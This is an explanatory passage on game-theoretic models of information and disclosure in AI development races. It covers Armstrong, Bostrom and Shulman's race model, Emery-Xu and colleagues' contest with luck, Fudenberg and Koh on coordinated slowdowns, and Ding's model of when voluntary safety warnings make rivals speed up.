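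Two recent models give further reasons for silence. In *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022), unravelling can fail because the audience has only a few possible actions. If B can only start a crash programme or not start one, A gains nothing by proving small differences that wouldn't change B's choice. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), the parties hold accurate observations of something that keeps changing, some more recent than others. If certifying an observation costs anything, only parties with recent ones will do so. A may therefore decline to share test results simply because they are a year old.

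### When the good news is what a leader hides

A state that is ahead in a race may want to look slow so that its rival doesn't speed up. If A is in this position, it has reason to hide the kind of results that a company would advertise to buyers, so B can't treat A's silence as a sign of weakness.

A state can prove that it has a powerful agent by demonstrating one, but no demonstration can prove that it doesn't have a better one in a classified laboratory. This stops unravelling from running in reverse. If every state wanted to look weak and could prove its weakness, the weakest would do so first, then the next weakest, until only the strongest was silent and everyone knew it was the strongest. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a common theme in earlier research is that unravelling fails if the audience doesn't know how much evidence someone has and that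 person can't prove they have no more.

Even sellers sometimes withhold favorable information about themselves. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) cites a study by Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and mid-ranked schools the most likely. In another study it cites, the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't display them, while restaurants with somewhat lower ratings did, to stand out from worse ones.

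If AI developers behave like the business schools, A's silence should make B less certain of where A stands without shifting its estimate up or down. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be behind, level or ahead. B expects A to stay silent 80 percent of the time if it is behind, because it has little to show, and 80 percent of the time if it is ahead, because it doesn't want to provoke a race. If the two are level, B expects silence only 30 percent of the time. If A then stays silent, B should put the chances at 42 percent that A is behind, 16 percent that it is level and 42 percent that it is ahead. B's average estimate hasn't moved, but B has more reason to fear a large lead. Its response depends on whether hidden progress makes competitors more or less careful.

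### Flyorov and the missing fission papers

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov correctly inferred that other countries were building an atomic bomb after papers on uranium disappeared from foreign journals. In 1940, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. He joined the armed forces after Germany invaded in 1941, but kept trying to follow uranium research. According to *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, an encyclopedia entry, foreign journals had regularly carried such papers before the war, and he took their disappearance to mean that the work had become secret.

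In April 1942 Flyorov wrote to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to restart its nuclear research. He had discovered that American journals were printing no new papers on nuclear physics, and rightly concluded that there was a secret project. The physicist Rudolf Peierls tells this story in his 1995 review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. American physicists had been withholding their work, and APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement asking for the publication of research kept back during the war.

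The silence was informative because Flyorov knew how much physicists normally published on fission. It had been one of the most active subjects in physics, and a whole field rarely runs out of results at once. But the silence could also have meant that physicists had moved to other war work. Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because most of the country's physicists had done so. An American who inferred a Soviet bomb project from the shortage of Soviet fission papers that winter would have been wrong.

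It is also uncertain how much Flyorov's inference mattered. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Meanwhile, Soviet intelligence had obtained a secret British report concluding that an atomic bomb was feasible, and had some information about a German project. On September 28, 1942, the State Committee of Defence's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume its research and report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb was possible. Peierls thought it was the intelligence that made Stalin consider the matter seriously, but Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, still worried that the British had planted it.

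## Does knowing who is ahead make a race more dangerous?

An offer of safety methods affects a race only if the rival acts differently once it knows more about the giver's progress. Researchers have compared races in which competitors know each other's capability with races in which they don't. In the best-known model, competitors who know more usually take more risk. In a later, more general version, knowing the rival's capability adds to the danger only when a small lead is very likely to bring victory. Work from 2026 suggests that hidden progress makes it harder for rivals to slow down together.

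### The rules of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, imagined several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value in that range equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety), and safety slows it down:

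score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and from then on only that team's safety level matters. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80 percent chance of working and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e is enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. When e is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for the team as a disaster.

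Total safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, a strong team can take every precaution and still beat most rivals. If µ is only 0.5 and everyone starts with total safety, the weakest possible team could overtake the strongest by dropping slightly more than half of its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team would gain by changing only its own. A team that cuts back a little on safety is a little more likely to win, but its victory is also a little more likely to end in disaster. How these two effects balance depends on what the team knows.

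### Three states of knowledge

Suppose first that there are two teams and neither knows even its own capability. They are in identical positions, so they choose the same safety, s, and each has an even chance of winning. If one of them trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s on average and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is ε × se/µ. Against that, the team would have won half the time anyway, and those victories are now riskier by ε, which costs it ε/2. Gain and cost are equal when

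s = µ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues thought this sort of ignorance was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Governments can't restore that ignorance by keeping secrets, so the useful comparison for them is between private information, where each team knows only its own capability, and public information, where each team knows everyone's.

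With private information, a team can match its safety to its own capability, x. Suppose every team chooses a safety of k times its capability. A rival that is one point more capable then scores only 1 − k points more, because it spends the rest on precautions. By trimming its safety by ε, a team can therefore overtake rivals that are up to ε/(1 − k) more capable, and its chance of winning rises by ε/((1 − k)µ). The prize for winning is now kx × e. The cost is ε times the team's existing chance of winning, which is x/µ. The two are equal when ke = 1 − k, so

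s = x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1.

Strong teams are careful and weak ones are reckless. The more capable team always wins, so a disaster is likely only if both teams are weak.

With public information, the leader looks at the gap between itself and its rival, written ∆. Say that the leader has chosen a safety of s. The laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − ∆, and its expected payoff would then be about s − ∆. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e). The laggard will accept defeat only if s(1 − e) is at least as large as s − ∆, which means that s can be no more than ∆/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

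s = ∆/e, up to a maximum of 1.

Close rivals cut safety when each knows how capable the other is. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.1, and the race has a 90 percent chance of ending in disaster. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the laggard could win with a safety just under 0.4, and it would prefer that to a win for the leader. The leader would be far better off if both were careful, but with enmity this high the laggard would gain nothing from that, so the leader can't count on the laggard to be careful.

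### Worked examples

Armstrong and colleagues calculated the overall risk by averaging the winner's risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. The results for two teams follow.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Risk if e = 1, µ = 2 | Risk if e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | Risk if e = 1, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(2e) | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability | x/(1 + e) | 33.3% | 77.8% | 1.3% |
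| Everyone's capability | ∆/e | 41.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% |

Ignorance is safest in all of these examples, and Armstrong and colleagues found that it always is. Public information is riskier than private information in the first and third examples but safer in the second.

Individual races show why. Let e be 1 and µ be 2, and suppose A's capability is 1.6 and B's is 1.5. If each knows only its own capability, A chooses a safety of 0.8, B chooses 0.75, and A wins with a 20 percent risk of disaster. If each also knows the other's, A sees a gap of 0.1 and cuts its safety to 0.1, so the risk rises to 90 percent. Now suppose B's capability is only 0.4. Without knowing this, A still chooses 0.8. If A knows, it can adopt total safety because B couldn't catch up even with no precautions, so the risk falls to zero.

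More generally, public information makes the winner safer if the weaker team has less than 1/(1 + e) of the stronger team's capability, where e is the enmity between them, unless the stronger team would have chosen total safety anyway. This threshold is one-half at an enmity of 1 and two-thirds at an enmity of 0.5, so public information makes the winner safer for more pairs of rivals when enmity is lower.

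When e is 1 and µ is 2, exactly half of all pairs become safer with public information. The average risk still goes up, because safety can't rise above 1. A leader that would have chosen a safety of 0.8 without this information can raise it by only 0.2 when it learns that its rival is weak, but may lower it by 0.7 when it learns that its rival is close. When e and µ are both 0.5, two-thirds of pairs become safer. Safety also has much more room to rise, because even the strongest possible team chooses a safety of only one-third if it can't see its rival.

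If µ is large, a race is much safer when information is private. With µ at 10 and enmity at 1, a team that knows only its own capability cuts safety only if its capability is below 2. Both teams are below 2 in 4 percent of races. With public information, the leader cuts safety whenever the gap is less than 1, however capable both teams are, and this happens in 19 percent of races.

More competitors can narrow the difference in risk. With five teams instead of two, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the risk is 60 percent with no information, 66.7 percent with private information and 67.2 percent with public information. The top two of five teams are usually close anyway. With no information or public information, adding teams always raises the risk unless it is already zero. With private information and a high µ, adding teams can lower the risk, because the winner of a crowded race is unlikely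 to be weak.

Armstrong and colleagues doubted that anyone could do much to change what teams know. Where this is possible, they suggested more sharing when capability and enmity are both low, and more secrecy when either is high. They also pointed out that secrecy can hinder the trust teams would need for any agreement to slow down. The journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), makes their advice conditional on the results holding up in "more realistic models and analysis".

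### When the leader can lose

Armstrong and colleagues had assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) built a more realistic model that includes luck. In a summary for a general audience, they gave the example of Enrico Fermi, who was the first to use graphite to slow neutrons in a reactor. The Soviets, who were behind, had already discovered that graphite could do this but failed to use it.

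The newer model has two states racing for a powerful military technology. Capability, safety and enmity work as before (although Emery-Xu and colleagues write enmity as η). The difference is that a higher score only makes victory more likely, according to a formula called a logistic contest function:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × (A's score − B's score)))

The number m measures decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If m is 0, A and B are equally likely to win. If A's score is 0.1 higher than B's, A wins 52 percent of the time when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6 and 88 percent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, A becomes certain to win and the model reduces to the older one.

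Emery-Xu and colleagues expected decisiveness to be low when researchers are still looking for an idea that works, and high when they are improving something that already exists.

Decisiveness matters most to rivals that know they are level. If one of them trims its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by εm/4. Winning instead of losing is again worth se, and the cost is again ε/2. So each chooses

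s = 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1.

With an enmity of 0.9, two evenly matched rivals choose total safety as long as m is below about 2.2. They choose a safety level of 0.37 when m is 6, and 0.11 when m is 20. In the older model they would choose zero. A little luck makes a large difference because a team that gives up its precautions for a slightly higher score may still lose.

In the same equations, with m still at 6 and enmity at 0.9, the risk of disaster falls as the gap widens. Level rivals face a 63 percent risk. If one leads by 0.5, it chooses a safety of about 0.63 while the laggard chooses 0.29, and the risk falls to about 46 percent. With a lead of 1, the leader adopts total safety, but a risk of about 10 percent remains because the laggard might get lucky and win with few precautions.

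Revealing capability therefore has two opposing effects. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues compared these effects at different levels of decisiveness (m), with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9. Private information was riskier than public information when m was below about 6, and less risky above that. They also proved that, at any level of decisiveness, a race in which no state knows anyone's capability is never riskier than one with private information.

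The crossover at 6 is specific to those values of µ and enmity, and it doesn't show how much riskier public information becomes. For the same values, the older model's formulas give a risk of about 49.5 percent with either kind of information. The newer model approaches the older one as m grows, so the extra risk from openness must shrink almost to nothing in extremely decisive races. At these values, then, openness is noticeably worse only over a middle range of m. With a larger µ, it would stay worse however decisive the race became.

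Luck improves safety more when information is public because the race is closer. In the older model, the leader gives up just enough safety to keep the laggard from overtaking, which leaves their scores equal. Even a little luck then changes the odds of winning, so both sides have less reason to cut corners on safety. With private information, the scores usually differ by more. Luck has to become quite important before it affects who wins, so the states become more careful at a slower rate as luck's role grows.

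### How decisive is a real race?

The development of the atomic bomb suggests that a race's decisiveness can change quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range was narrow enough for the United States to forecast accurately when it would have a bomb. Over the same period, scientists stopped publishing their results and American spending rose sharply, reaching 0.4 percent of national income in 1944. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a race that became more decisive and therefore more dangerous. But the United States also entered the war in December 1941, which would have been reason enough to hurry.

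Emery-Xu and colleagues classify their other historical examples by the size of the gap and whether the states knew it. They see Sputnik as a small gap made public and the supposed missile gap as a large one that nobody could check. Their example of a hidden programme that caused no race is South Africa, which assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without its rivals building their own. They use most signatories of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to illustrate the calming effect of a large, public gap, since these states know how far behind they are and don't try to catch up. All four cases fit the model, but they were chosen as illustrations, and each has other possible explanations. For example, South Africa's neighbours could hardly have built a bomb even if they had known about its programme.

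Emery-Xu and colleagues also thought that AI laboratories' behaviour counted against the older model, which predicts that close rivals will abandon safety if they can see each other's capabilities. Leading laboratories regularly published their capabilities and still invested heavily in safety. This may have been luck, or companies may want safe products because customers will pay for them, which neither model includes.

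In 2023 they warned that excitement about language models could make the AI race seem more decisive than it was, and cited experts who believed transformative AI was decades away. That is less reassuring now. If progress is as predictable as OpenAI's loss curve made it look, small leads should matter more. But outsiders still disagree about why that curve bent, so luck or undisclosed ideas may play a larger role than the curve suggests.

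The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster may also not hold for military AI. An army that comes second will still deploy its target-recognition systems and network agents. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version in which the loser's safety counts for up to half of total safety. Each state then had less reason to prioritize safety, since part of the benefit depended on the other side's choice. With no information, µ at 1.44, enmity at 0.9 and almost no luck, the risk rose from 20 percent when only the winner's safety counted to 56 percent when both sides' safety counted equally. The same change also raised the risk when information was private or public.

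### Why an offer is different

Armstrong and Emery-Xu both compared races in which every competitor knows its rivals' capability with races in which none does. Competitors in these models can't change what they know about each other, whereas A chooses whether to offer its safety methods.

An offer also leaves B only partly informed. In the earlier example, a test for military agents raised B's belief that A had a working multi-day agent from 20 to 50 percent, whereas public information would have made B certain. Armstrong and colleagues mentioned vague information about capability as a possible refinement but left it out. A may also learn nothing about B by making an offer, while public information in both models goes to everyone. A race in which only one side learns about the other's capability might be safer or riskier than either of the cases they studied.

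A's decision to make the offer matters too, because B will ask why A made it. If A would offer a test only when it was comfortably ahead, B learns something from the offer that it wouldn't learn from a rule that revealed everyone's capability on the same day. Emery-Xu and colleagues named voluntary disclosure and spying as subjects for future research. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, November 2026) models one form of voluntary disclosure, in which a laboratory decides whether to publish a warning.

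These differences make it risky to apply the percentages to the United States and China. Emery-Xu and colleagues advised in their summary against relying too much on any single model, including their own. The reasoning about gaps is easier to apply than the numbers. An offer that persuades B it is just behind is dangerous if B is hostile and small leads are decisive. Another offer could calm B if it shows that B has no realistic chance of catching up, or if B had imagined a much stronger competitor close behind it.

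### Slowing down together

In both models, competitors choose their level of safety once, and the race then ends. Real competitors can watch each other for years and respond. If each would slow down as long as the other did, information could help them by making cheating easier to spot.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two firms that care only about profit would voluntarily slow down so that safety research could catch up. They studied this question in September 2026, soon after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for developers to slow down for that reason. They thought the answer might also apply to the United States and China.

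In the model, each firm continually chooses how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a steady speed, g, between 0 and 1. While the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, there is a constant danger of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's rises. The firms are pacing if both advance at speed g, and racing if both advance at full speed.

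The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the firms cannot sustain pacing, because whatever one firm does, the other would earn more by racing. If the danger is high, they can. At intermediate levels of danger, both pacing and racing are stable, and what each firm does depends on what it expects from the other.

Fudenberg and Koh then let the firms hide their progress. A new model stays inside the firm for a period L before it is deployed, and only then can the rival see it. A firm that secretly switches to full speed gains on its rival at a rate of 1 − g, so by the time its rival notices, it has built up a hidden lead of

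L × (1 − g).

The rival can respond by racing too, but it will not recover the lost ground. A longer delay means a bigger head start, which makes cheating more tempting.

For example, suppose safety research advances at half of full speed. Suppose also that a year of full-speed work raises a firm's own profits by about 20 percent and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent, and that firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year. If getting ahead of safety research carries a steady disaster risk of 6 percent a year, pacing can survive only if progress stays hidden for no more than about ten and a half months. At 7.5 percent, the limit rises to about two years and eight months, because cheating is also more dangerous for the cheater. Pacing fails below 5 percent even if progress is hardly hidden, and at 10 percent or more it can survive however long progress stays hidden.

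This is an argument for openness, because firms that would both rather pace can do so in more circumstances if they reveal what they have built before they deploy it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing evaluators such as METR inside the companies to track their progress. Openness doesn't guarantee restraint, because in the model with hidden progress it remains a stable outcome for both firms to race, however long the delay. It also won't help when the danger is too low for either firm to want to pace.

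In the older models, a team in a one-off race can use news of a close rival only to decide how much safety to give up. A firm that expects to meet its rival again can use the same news to check that the rival is keeping to the pace, and the rival has a reason to comply because it knows it is being checked.

A single offer of safety methods would provide little of that checking. A test that A wrote in the spring reveals something about A's agents at that time, but B would also need to know about them in the autumn, and A would need similar information about B. Regular exchanges of recent test results would be closer to what Fudenberg and Koh have in mind. A single offer could even do harm. If A had promised to keep to an agreed pace and then offered a test that only a more advanced developer could have written, B might conclude that A had broken its promise.

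More openness isn't always better if the rivals distrust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied firms that can stop development but can't restart it. Each firm learns only after a random delay that the other has stopped. If the news travels too slowly, both firms may keep racing until disaster strikes, since a firm that stopped would lose ground for a long time before its rival noticed and stopped too.

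Fudenberg and Koh then supposed that some firms will never stop, whatever their rivals do. In one of their numerical examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is reasonable, meaning that it is willing to stop in some circumstances. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, two reasonable firms can still agree to stop at the same moment. If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, they can't. Each firm can then find out whether the other has stopped without losing much, so it prefers to keep going until it sees proof, and neither stops. Stopping first is worthwhile only if news takes less than about 0.56 units to arrive, because a reasonable rival will then notice almost at once and stop too.

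## When does a voluntary safety disclosure make a rival speed up?

A laboratory that publishes a safety warning gives its competitors a reason to slow down, because the danger is real, but it may also give them a reason to speed up, because advanced projects run into such dangers more often than early ones. Haotian Ding, an economist at Renmin University of China, modelled which effect is stronger when the laboratory can choose whether to disclose. In the model, a rival speeds up only if proof of a hazard usually comes from laboratories worth trying to catch up with, and even then it often doesn't. Warnings that laboratories give without any outside reward lower the risk of an accident, even though some of them make a rival speed up.

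### Speaking to one audience while another listens

Bhattacharya and Ritter (1980) studied a version of this problem that predates AI in *Innovation and Communication*. In their example, a firm needs to sell new shares to pay for a promising project. It can't describe the project to investors without also describing it to competitors, but if it keeps quiet, investors might pay only $60 for shares worth $100. The firm can raise the price by publishing some of its results, but competitors then get those results too, which makes the shares worth slightly less than $100.

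In the full version, Bhattacharya and Ritter (1983) placed the firm in a research race, where knowledge is valuable because it makes a discovery more likely or brings it closer. Whatever the firm discloses helps its competitors in the same way, which reduces the value of the knowledge it keeps private. The firm therefore compromises by disclosing only enough to convince investors that it has more.

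Haotian Ding's model keeps the two audiences but changes what they learn. The laboratory's warning is meant for defenders, such as the companies that maintain vulnerable software, and contains no technical instructions or performance figures. A competitor can infer progress only from the fact that the laboratory found the hazard and chose to report it.

### The choice to warn

Laboratory A has just finished a safety evaluation. It knows whether the evaluation produced proof of a dangerous capability, and whether its research has reached a milestone that would make the laboratory "advanced". Laboratory B knows neither. A can publish a warning only if it has proof, but it can always stay silent.

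B can verify the proof, so after a warning it has no doubt about the hazard, but the warning doesn't settle its doubt about the milestone. Defenders then take precautions, as they did after Anthropic's April 2026 warning about its Claude Mythos Preview model, the paper's opening example. B decides whether to keep its planned pace or speed up, perhaps by bringing forward a training run or moving engineers and chips to capability work.

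Six quantities determine the outcome. The values in the table come from the paper's numerical example, in arbitrary units of gain and loss.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that a laboratory with proof of a hazard is advanced | 0.7 |
| u | Chance of A being advanced above which B gains by speeding up after a warning | 0.6 |
| b | A's gain from warning, before any costs | 4 |
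| K_H | A's loss if B speeds up and A is advanced | 3 |
| K_L | A's loss if B speeds up and A is not advanced | 1 |
| b† | Value of b at which B begins to speed up after every warning | 6.6 |

The threshold u comes from B's own accounts. Speeding up is worth 10 to B if A is advanced, because B might still capture a market that A is about to win, and nothing if A isn't. It costs B 3 in money and ordinary accident risk, and another 3 if the hazard is real, because rushing is then more dangerous. After a warning the total cost is therefore 6, and B gains by speeding up only if the chance that A is advanced is above 6/10. If v_H and v_L are the values of speeding up against an advanced and a less advanced A, c is the basic cost and h is the extra cost of a confirmed hazard, the general formula is

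u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L).

Before any news, B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A has found a hazard and a 22 percent chance that A is advanced. B would gain 2.2 on average by speeding up but lose 3.6, so it keeps to its plan.

### Why q has to exceed u

Suppose a law required every laboratory to publish any proof of a hazard. B would know that 70 percent of the laboratories publishing such reports were advanced. Speeding up after a report would give B an average benefit of 7 against a loss of 6, so B would speed up. If the confirmed hazard reduced B's payoff by 4 instead of 3, u would rise to 0.7, and B would gain nothing by speeding up.

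The same comparison determines whether B ever speeds up after a voluntary warning. When laboratories can choose, advanced ones are no more inclined to give a warning than others, so a voluntary warning can't be stronger evidence of progress than a compulsory one. B therefore never speeds up if q is no higher than u.

B speeds up only if the hazard is strong evidence that A has reached a valuable milestone and the prize is large enough to outweigh the danger that the warning confirmed. If early and advanced projects found hazards equally often, B would learn nothing about A's progress from a warning. It would learn only that rushing was riskier than it had thought, and would stick to its plan.

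### Why advanced laboratories stay silent more often

A warning costs A something to prepare. It may have to pay for independent checks, coordinate with other companies and remove details that attackers could use. A warns if its gain covers this cost and the loss it expects from pursuit. With x as the chance that B speeds up, A warns when

cost ≤ b − K × x,

where K is K_H or K_L. An advanced laboratory has a valuable lead to lose, so K_H is larger than K_L and the advanced laboratory needs a cheaper warning before it will speak.

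In the example, preparation costs are spread evenly between 0 and 12. Suppose 1,000 laboratories have proof of a hazard and 700 of them are advanced. If B never responded to warnings, every laboratory with a cost below 4 would publish, producing about 233 warnings from advanced laboratories and 100 from the others. B would then gain by speeding up, since 70 percent of warnings would come from advanced laboratories.

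If B sped up after every warning, advanced laboratories would publish only if their cost was below 1, and other laboratories only if their cost was below 3. About 58 warnings would come from advanced laboratories and 75 from the others. Because only 44 percent of warnings would come from laboratories worth chasing, B would lose by speeding up.

The model's equilibrium therefore lies between the two. 18.18 percent of the advanced laboratories and 28.28 percent of the others issue warnings, and B speeds up after 60.61 percent of those warnings. About 127 warnings come from advanced laboratories and 85 from the others, which puts the share from advanced laboratories at exactly 60 percent. At that share, B neither gains nor loses by speeding up, so it is willing to do so only some of the time.

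The chance of pursuit is b/b†, up to a maximum of 1, and

b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u).

With the example's values, this is 3 + (0.3 × 0.6 × 2)/0.1 = 6.6, and 4/6.6 gives 60.61 percent. The small denominator matters because when q is only slightly above u, a little extra silence from advanced laboratories makes pursuit unprofitable, so b† is high and B responds less often.

Two laboratories with the same proof can behave differently. If preparing the warning lowers each one's payoff by 3, the less advanced laboratory publishes because it would accept a loss of up to about 3.39. The more advanced one stays silent because it would accept a loss of only about 2.18.

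B allows for this when it reads a warning. It fully accepts the proof of the hazard, but puts the chance that A is advanced at 60 percent instead of the 70 percent it would infer from a compulsory report. Silence changes B's estimate much less, lowering it from 22 to about 20 percent, because most silent laboratories have nothing to report, as in Dye's model of managers who may or may not have news.

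There is some evidence from the drug industry that firms disclose less when disclosure could hurt them in the market. Kao (2025), in *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, found that when a competitor's drug won approval, a firm became 13 percent less likely to report its own clinical trial results. This doesn't show that the firms with the most valuable leads hide the most, which is the more specific claim in Haotian Ding's model. The comparison with safety warnings is also limited, because drug trials reveal a product's quality while a warning reveals a shared danger.

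### What happens when someone pays for warnings

A government that wants more warnings might pay for them or promise lighter penalties to laboratories that report. Either would raise b, as would good publicity. The table shows the example at four levels of b, with everything else fixed. When b is 0.75, A gets no outside reward, and its only gain is a lower chance of having an accident itself.

| Gain from warning (b) | Advanced laboratories that warn | Others that warn | Chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory | Chance of pursuit after a warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
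|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3.4% | 5.3% | 60% | 11.4% | −0.0202 |
| 2.475 | 11.3% | 17.5% | 60% | 37.5% | −0.0394 |
| 4 | 18.2% | 28.3% | 60% | 60.6% | −0.0244 |
| 7 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 60.9% | 100% | +0.0767 |

From the first row to the third, warnings become more than five times as common and B becomes more than five times as likely to pursue after each one, but B's belief about the sender doesn't change. A larger reward leads more laboratories to warn, and the proportional increase is larger among advanced laboratories, which had been more reluctant. If B's behaviour stayed the same, more than 60 percent of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and B would want to pursue every time. But as B pursues more often, it deters some advanced laboratories from warning, until their share of warnings returns to 60 percent, the only level at which B is willing to pursue after some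 warnings and not others.

Below b†, doubling b doubles both the number of warnings and the chance of pursuit after each, so total pursuit quadruples. An official who checked only that published warnings were accurate and came from the same mix of laboratories as before would miss this increase. Haotian Ding suggests comparing the public warnings with confidential records of compulsory tests, which would show what laboratories had found but not published.

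The belief stays exactly constant only because the model has one rival with one threshold. If there are many possible rivals, some with spare chips and others without, each has its own threshold, and a larger reward raises the belief slightly. Pursuit still increases, and when the rivals are similar, it still prevents most of the rise in belief. Rewards also increase both reporting and pursuit under many other assumptions about how preparation costs vary.

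### Why unrewarded warnings reduce accidents

In the example, defenders who act on a warning cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while B speeding up despite the hazard adds 4 points. A warning therefore reduces risk on average as long as B speeds up less than three-quarters of the time. When b is 4, B speeds up after 60.61 percent of warnings, which adds about 2.4 points on average, so each warning lowers risk by about 0.6 points. The overall reduction is only 0.0244 points because 4.24 percent of all projects produce a warning.

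Without outside rewards, A's self-interest, not that arithmetic, keeps the rate of pursuit below three-quarters. Suppose A would lose 25 in an accident. The precautions that follow a warning reduce A's expected loss by 3 percent of that, or 0.75. Pursuit raises it by at least 4 percent, or 1, even before counting any damage to A's lead. If A expected B to speed up more than 75 percent of the time, it would lose by warning even if preparation were free.

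In general, if L is A's own loss in an accident, σ is the reduction in risk from defensive action and d is the increase from pursuit, an unrewarded laboratory warns only when

L × (σ − d × x) ≥ preparation cost + expected competitive loss.

Neither term on the right can be negative, so the expression in brackets can't be either. This means the defensive benefit is at least as large as the danger from pursuit. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, because A's choice shows what A expects. An outsider can use it without knowing how much damage pursuit would do, as long as they know that A would share in the damage and chose to speak anyway.

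In the model, unrewarded warnings are safe but rare. When b is 0.75, only about 4 percent of laboratories with proof publish it. A ignores accident losses to B and everyone else, so it warns less often than would be best overall. A modest reward corrects this, and in the example risk is lowest when b is 2.475. When b is above 4.95, warnings do more harm than good. If A's own loss in an accident were large enough, it would already have enough reason to warn, and any reward would raise the risk.

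With these values, the model also allows an outcome in which nobody warns. If every laboratory expects B to read any warning as a sign of great progress and pursue whoever gave it, they all stay silent, and B never learns that its reading was wrong. This can happen whenever b is no higher than K_L. Haotian Ding rejects this outcome because B should realise that a less advanced laboratory would gain more by breaking the silence. That is a lot to expect a nervous rival to work out, so voluntary disclosure might fail to start in practice.

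### What if the sender doesn't bear the loss?

The safety result would fail if A didn't care about the accident that pursuit might cause. If A instead loses nothing in an accident but gains 5 from the publicity, its loss from pursuit is purely competitive, 2 if it is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Then b† falls to 5.6 and B speeds up after 89 percent of warnings. Each warning still removes 3 points of risk through defensive action but adds nearly 3.6 through pursuit, so A's willingness to publish makes the world slightly more dangerous.

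A can also bear the losses from some accidents but not from those caused by B's rush to catch up. Haotian Ding gives the case of a warning that protects A's own users while B's pursuit endangers outsiders. In a military version, A publishes a flaw in a common navigation component so that suppliers will repair it before A's drones crash. B infers that A has a new drone fleet and rushes its own into service. If B's drones then kill civilians in a third country, A suffers little. But if B rushes out faulty early-warning software, A is in danger too, and the model's result is more reassuring.

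A also has to predict B's response correctly. The calculation uses the level of pursuit that A expects, and the model assumes this expectation is right. A laboratory that expected B to respond 10 percent of the time, when the true figure was 90, could publish in good faith and raise the risk. Governments that know little about each other's programmes could easily make mistakes of this size. The result also covers only the chance of an accident, not its severity or other harms from a more intense race, such as a greater readiness to use the weapons.

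### When news of a lead discourages a rival

B speeds up in this model because it can still catch A. If A were so far ahead that B couldn't catch it, B would gain less from speeding up when A was advanced, and news of A's progress would discourage B. Advanced laboratories would then have more reason to disclose than the others, and B would no longer have reason to discount a warning.

According to Haotian Ding, two other papers from 2026 focus on this kind of deterrence. Kocourek and Kováč work out when revealing a breakthrough discourages a rival from continuing its research. Shao and colleagues study milestones that reveal both that the task is feasible and that the leader is further ahead. Firms disclose these milestones when the wider lead discourages the rival more than the task's feasibility encourages it.

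*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021), an earlier version of the first paper, shows how the balance can change within one race. It models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. At every moment, each firm chooses how hard to work. More effort brings the next breakthrough sooner, but each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. A firm can prove that it has made its first breakthrough without revealing how, as Samsung did with a video of its folding phone.

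News of a rival's breakthrough slows a firm that is now behind but speeds up one that is now level. Kocourek's equations for a race with public progress give the size of these effects. At a research difficulty of 0.2 on the paper's scale, a firm with no breakthrough cuts its effort by about 29 percent when its rival makes one. A firm that already has one raises its effort by about 36 percent, because both firms are now one step from the prize.

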